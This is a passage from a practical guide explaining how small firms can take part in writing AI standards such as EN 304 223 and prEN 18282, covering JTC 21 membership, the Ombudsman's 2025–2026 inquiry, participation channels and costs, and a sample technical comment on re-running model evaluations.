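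Small firms can use the European Commission's review criteria to support their arguments at the enquiry. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. If a draft required every provider to employ a security specialist, for instance, a small firm could point out that the Commission might refuse to cite the standard. After citation, only member states and the European Parliament can make a formal objection.

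### How ETSI and NIST differ

Companies can join ETSI directly and send staff to write its standards. National bodies make the final decision on a European Standard, but by then the text may be largely settled. A small firm that wanted to change EN 304 223 had its best chance in 2024, during the consultation on the British code it was based on. Firms that want to influence the next ETSI standard should watch for government consultations on the same subject.

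NIST asks the public directly for comments, but it alone decides what to change. For its draft AI profile, NIST (2026) held three online sessions, open to anyone, with 500 places each. The sessions ran from 7 to 10 p.m. Paris and Berlin time, which might suit the owner of a small firm. People who could not attend could send comments by email.

### Who writes the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

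| Type of organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list. Most European companies had only one.

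The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It may also over-represent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

The Commission later cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This result and the campaigners' finding that corporations and consultancies made up 55% could both be right, because the task group may have counted consultants as independents. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list were counted that way, corporations would have only 38% of the places. The full results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how the task group classified consultants or how many people answered.

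Neither set of published figures shows how many experts come from small firms.

### The case against large companies, and the reply

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large companies have advantages beyond numbers. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and its employees can then support each other's comments as if they came from different countries. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to declare who pays them. Large companies can also offer their internal policies as a first draft, and the closer the standard stays to a company's policy, the less that company has to change.

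Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and it does not show how often such things happen. But it fits what is known about costs, since a company with offices in ten countries can afford to follow a standard's development far more closely than a firm of twelve people can.

Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the critics, wants strict, enforceable rules to protect fundamental rights, while many small firms want less work. Small firms may still have good reason to oppose the loose wording that some large companies are said to prefer, since a small firm may have to pay somebody to interpret it.

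Delay hurts small firms too. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission ruled that standard unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation.

In reply to the criticism, the Commission argues that writing technical standards requires people who build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of those standards. CEN-CENELEC points to its principles of openness and consensus, and to a public enquiry that anyone can answer. Sending more experts does not give a company more votes, because only national bodies vote. Experts must also work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when an employer pays their salary and travel.

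These safeguards work best when the national committees are balanced, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that several were not. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch AI committee and more than half of the 89 on the British one, which had two members from civil society. The consensus rule also protects only those who know a discussion is taking place.

In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung, a professor there, calls on the Commission to issue common specifications after a public debate, as a more open alternative. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to issue them, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

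### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September.

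The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, since these would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

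In her letter of April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), Anjinho acknowledged the efforts to include more groups but saw unresolved questions about the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not ruled on whether the public must also have access to drafting documents.

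The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). She still asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, but she cannot force it to, so small firms should not count on seeing the minutes soon.

### Channels for a small firm

The times in the table are rough estimates for planning and do not come from a survey.

| Channel | Time | Money | What the firm can influence |
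|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | 2 hours to describe a problem | Existing membership fee | The association's response |
| Small Business Standards | 2 hours to describe a problem | None | What its experts propose |
| Comment at the public enquiry | 1–2 days | Possibly the price of the draft | The wording of one or two provisions |
| National mirror committee | 6 days a year | A fee in many countries | National comments and votes |
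| Working group | 25 days a year | Travel, and any national fee | The draft itself |
| Working group, with a grant | 25 days a year, plus the application | The grant may cover part of the cost | The draft itself |

At €40 an hour, 25 eight-hour days cost €8,000, more than the €7,200 estimated for the bicycle shop's whole first year under EN 304 223. Joining a working group therefore makes sense only for a firm whose main product depends on the standard, such as the software company that ranks job applicants. Newcomers can also face delays, and one expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

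A mirror committee is a national group that follows a European committee and prepares the country's comments and votes. Members can work in their own language, according to SBS's *How are standards drafted*. An officer active in one mirror committee estimated that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the text. A member from a small firm who reads the drafts and sends usable wording could therefore have more influence than the size of the committee suggests.

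Article 6 of the EU's standardisation regulation requires national standards bodies to make it easier for SMEs to take part, for example through lower fees or free access to drafts. A firm should ask about both before it pays. Some bodies let people read drafts online for free during the enquiry.

BSI accepts comments on *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* at the proposal stage, through an online form or a template sent by email. The online page showed no comments. It does not count comments sent by other routes, but a small firm that writes early may face less competition than it expects.

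Small Business Standards (SBS) has received €1.65 million in EU grants for its work on all kinds of standards. It has no vote, but it leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A different group is writing the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, so SBS has less direct influence over its requirements. SBS can still comment on them, as can the 17 organisations that Smith counts as partners or liaisons of the committee.

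Grants can pay for some experts' work on standards. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that has offered fellowships for this work, lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for CEN-CENELEC's standard on quality management. A small firm should check whether a call is open before planning around a grant.

Firms that only want to know when to comment can read ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is free and covers the European and international committees.

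### A comment the bicycle shop could send

The bicycle shop could send this comment on the duty in EN 304 223 to re-run evaluations on released models:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Clause | EN 304 223, provision 5.2.3-3 |
| Type of comment | Technical |
| Problem | The provision does not specify which evaluations to re-run, or whether an update to a hosted model counts as a new release. A shop with twelve staff cannot repeat the supplier's tests, because it has neither the test data nor access to the model's parameters. Published results do not show whether the shop's own assistant protects customers' orders. |
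| Replacement wording | Before using a released model, and whenever they learn that it has changed, Developers and System Operators shall test the AI system that contains it against the threats identified under provision 5.1.3-1. For the model itself, System Operators without access to its parameters may rely on evaluations that its Developer has published. |

The comment deals with one provision, describes a real difficulty and proposes wording the committee could use. That wording would apply equally to a large bank with a hosted model and includes no exemption based on size, so other members have less reason to see it as special pleading.

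It would also improve security slightly. At present, a firm that relies on published evaluations, as ETSI's guide allows, never has to test its own set-up. Under the new wording, the shop would have to resend its thirty test messages after each change it knew about, which might take an hour.

The committee could object that a firm which never checks for changes would never have to repeat its tests. The shop could answer by adding "and at least once a year". It should put any request for suppliers to announce model changes in a separate comment. Large suppliers may resist that duty, and if the two ideas were in one comment, the committee could reject both.

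EN 304 223 is already in force, so the shop would have to send the comment to ETSI's support staff or to its own national standards body for the next revision. It could also propose the same test for TS 104 216, ETSI's planned specification for conformity assessment. If that text is still open to changes, the shop may get an answer sooner, and auditors would have a common rule for what counts as re-running an evaluation.
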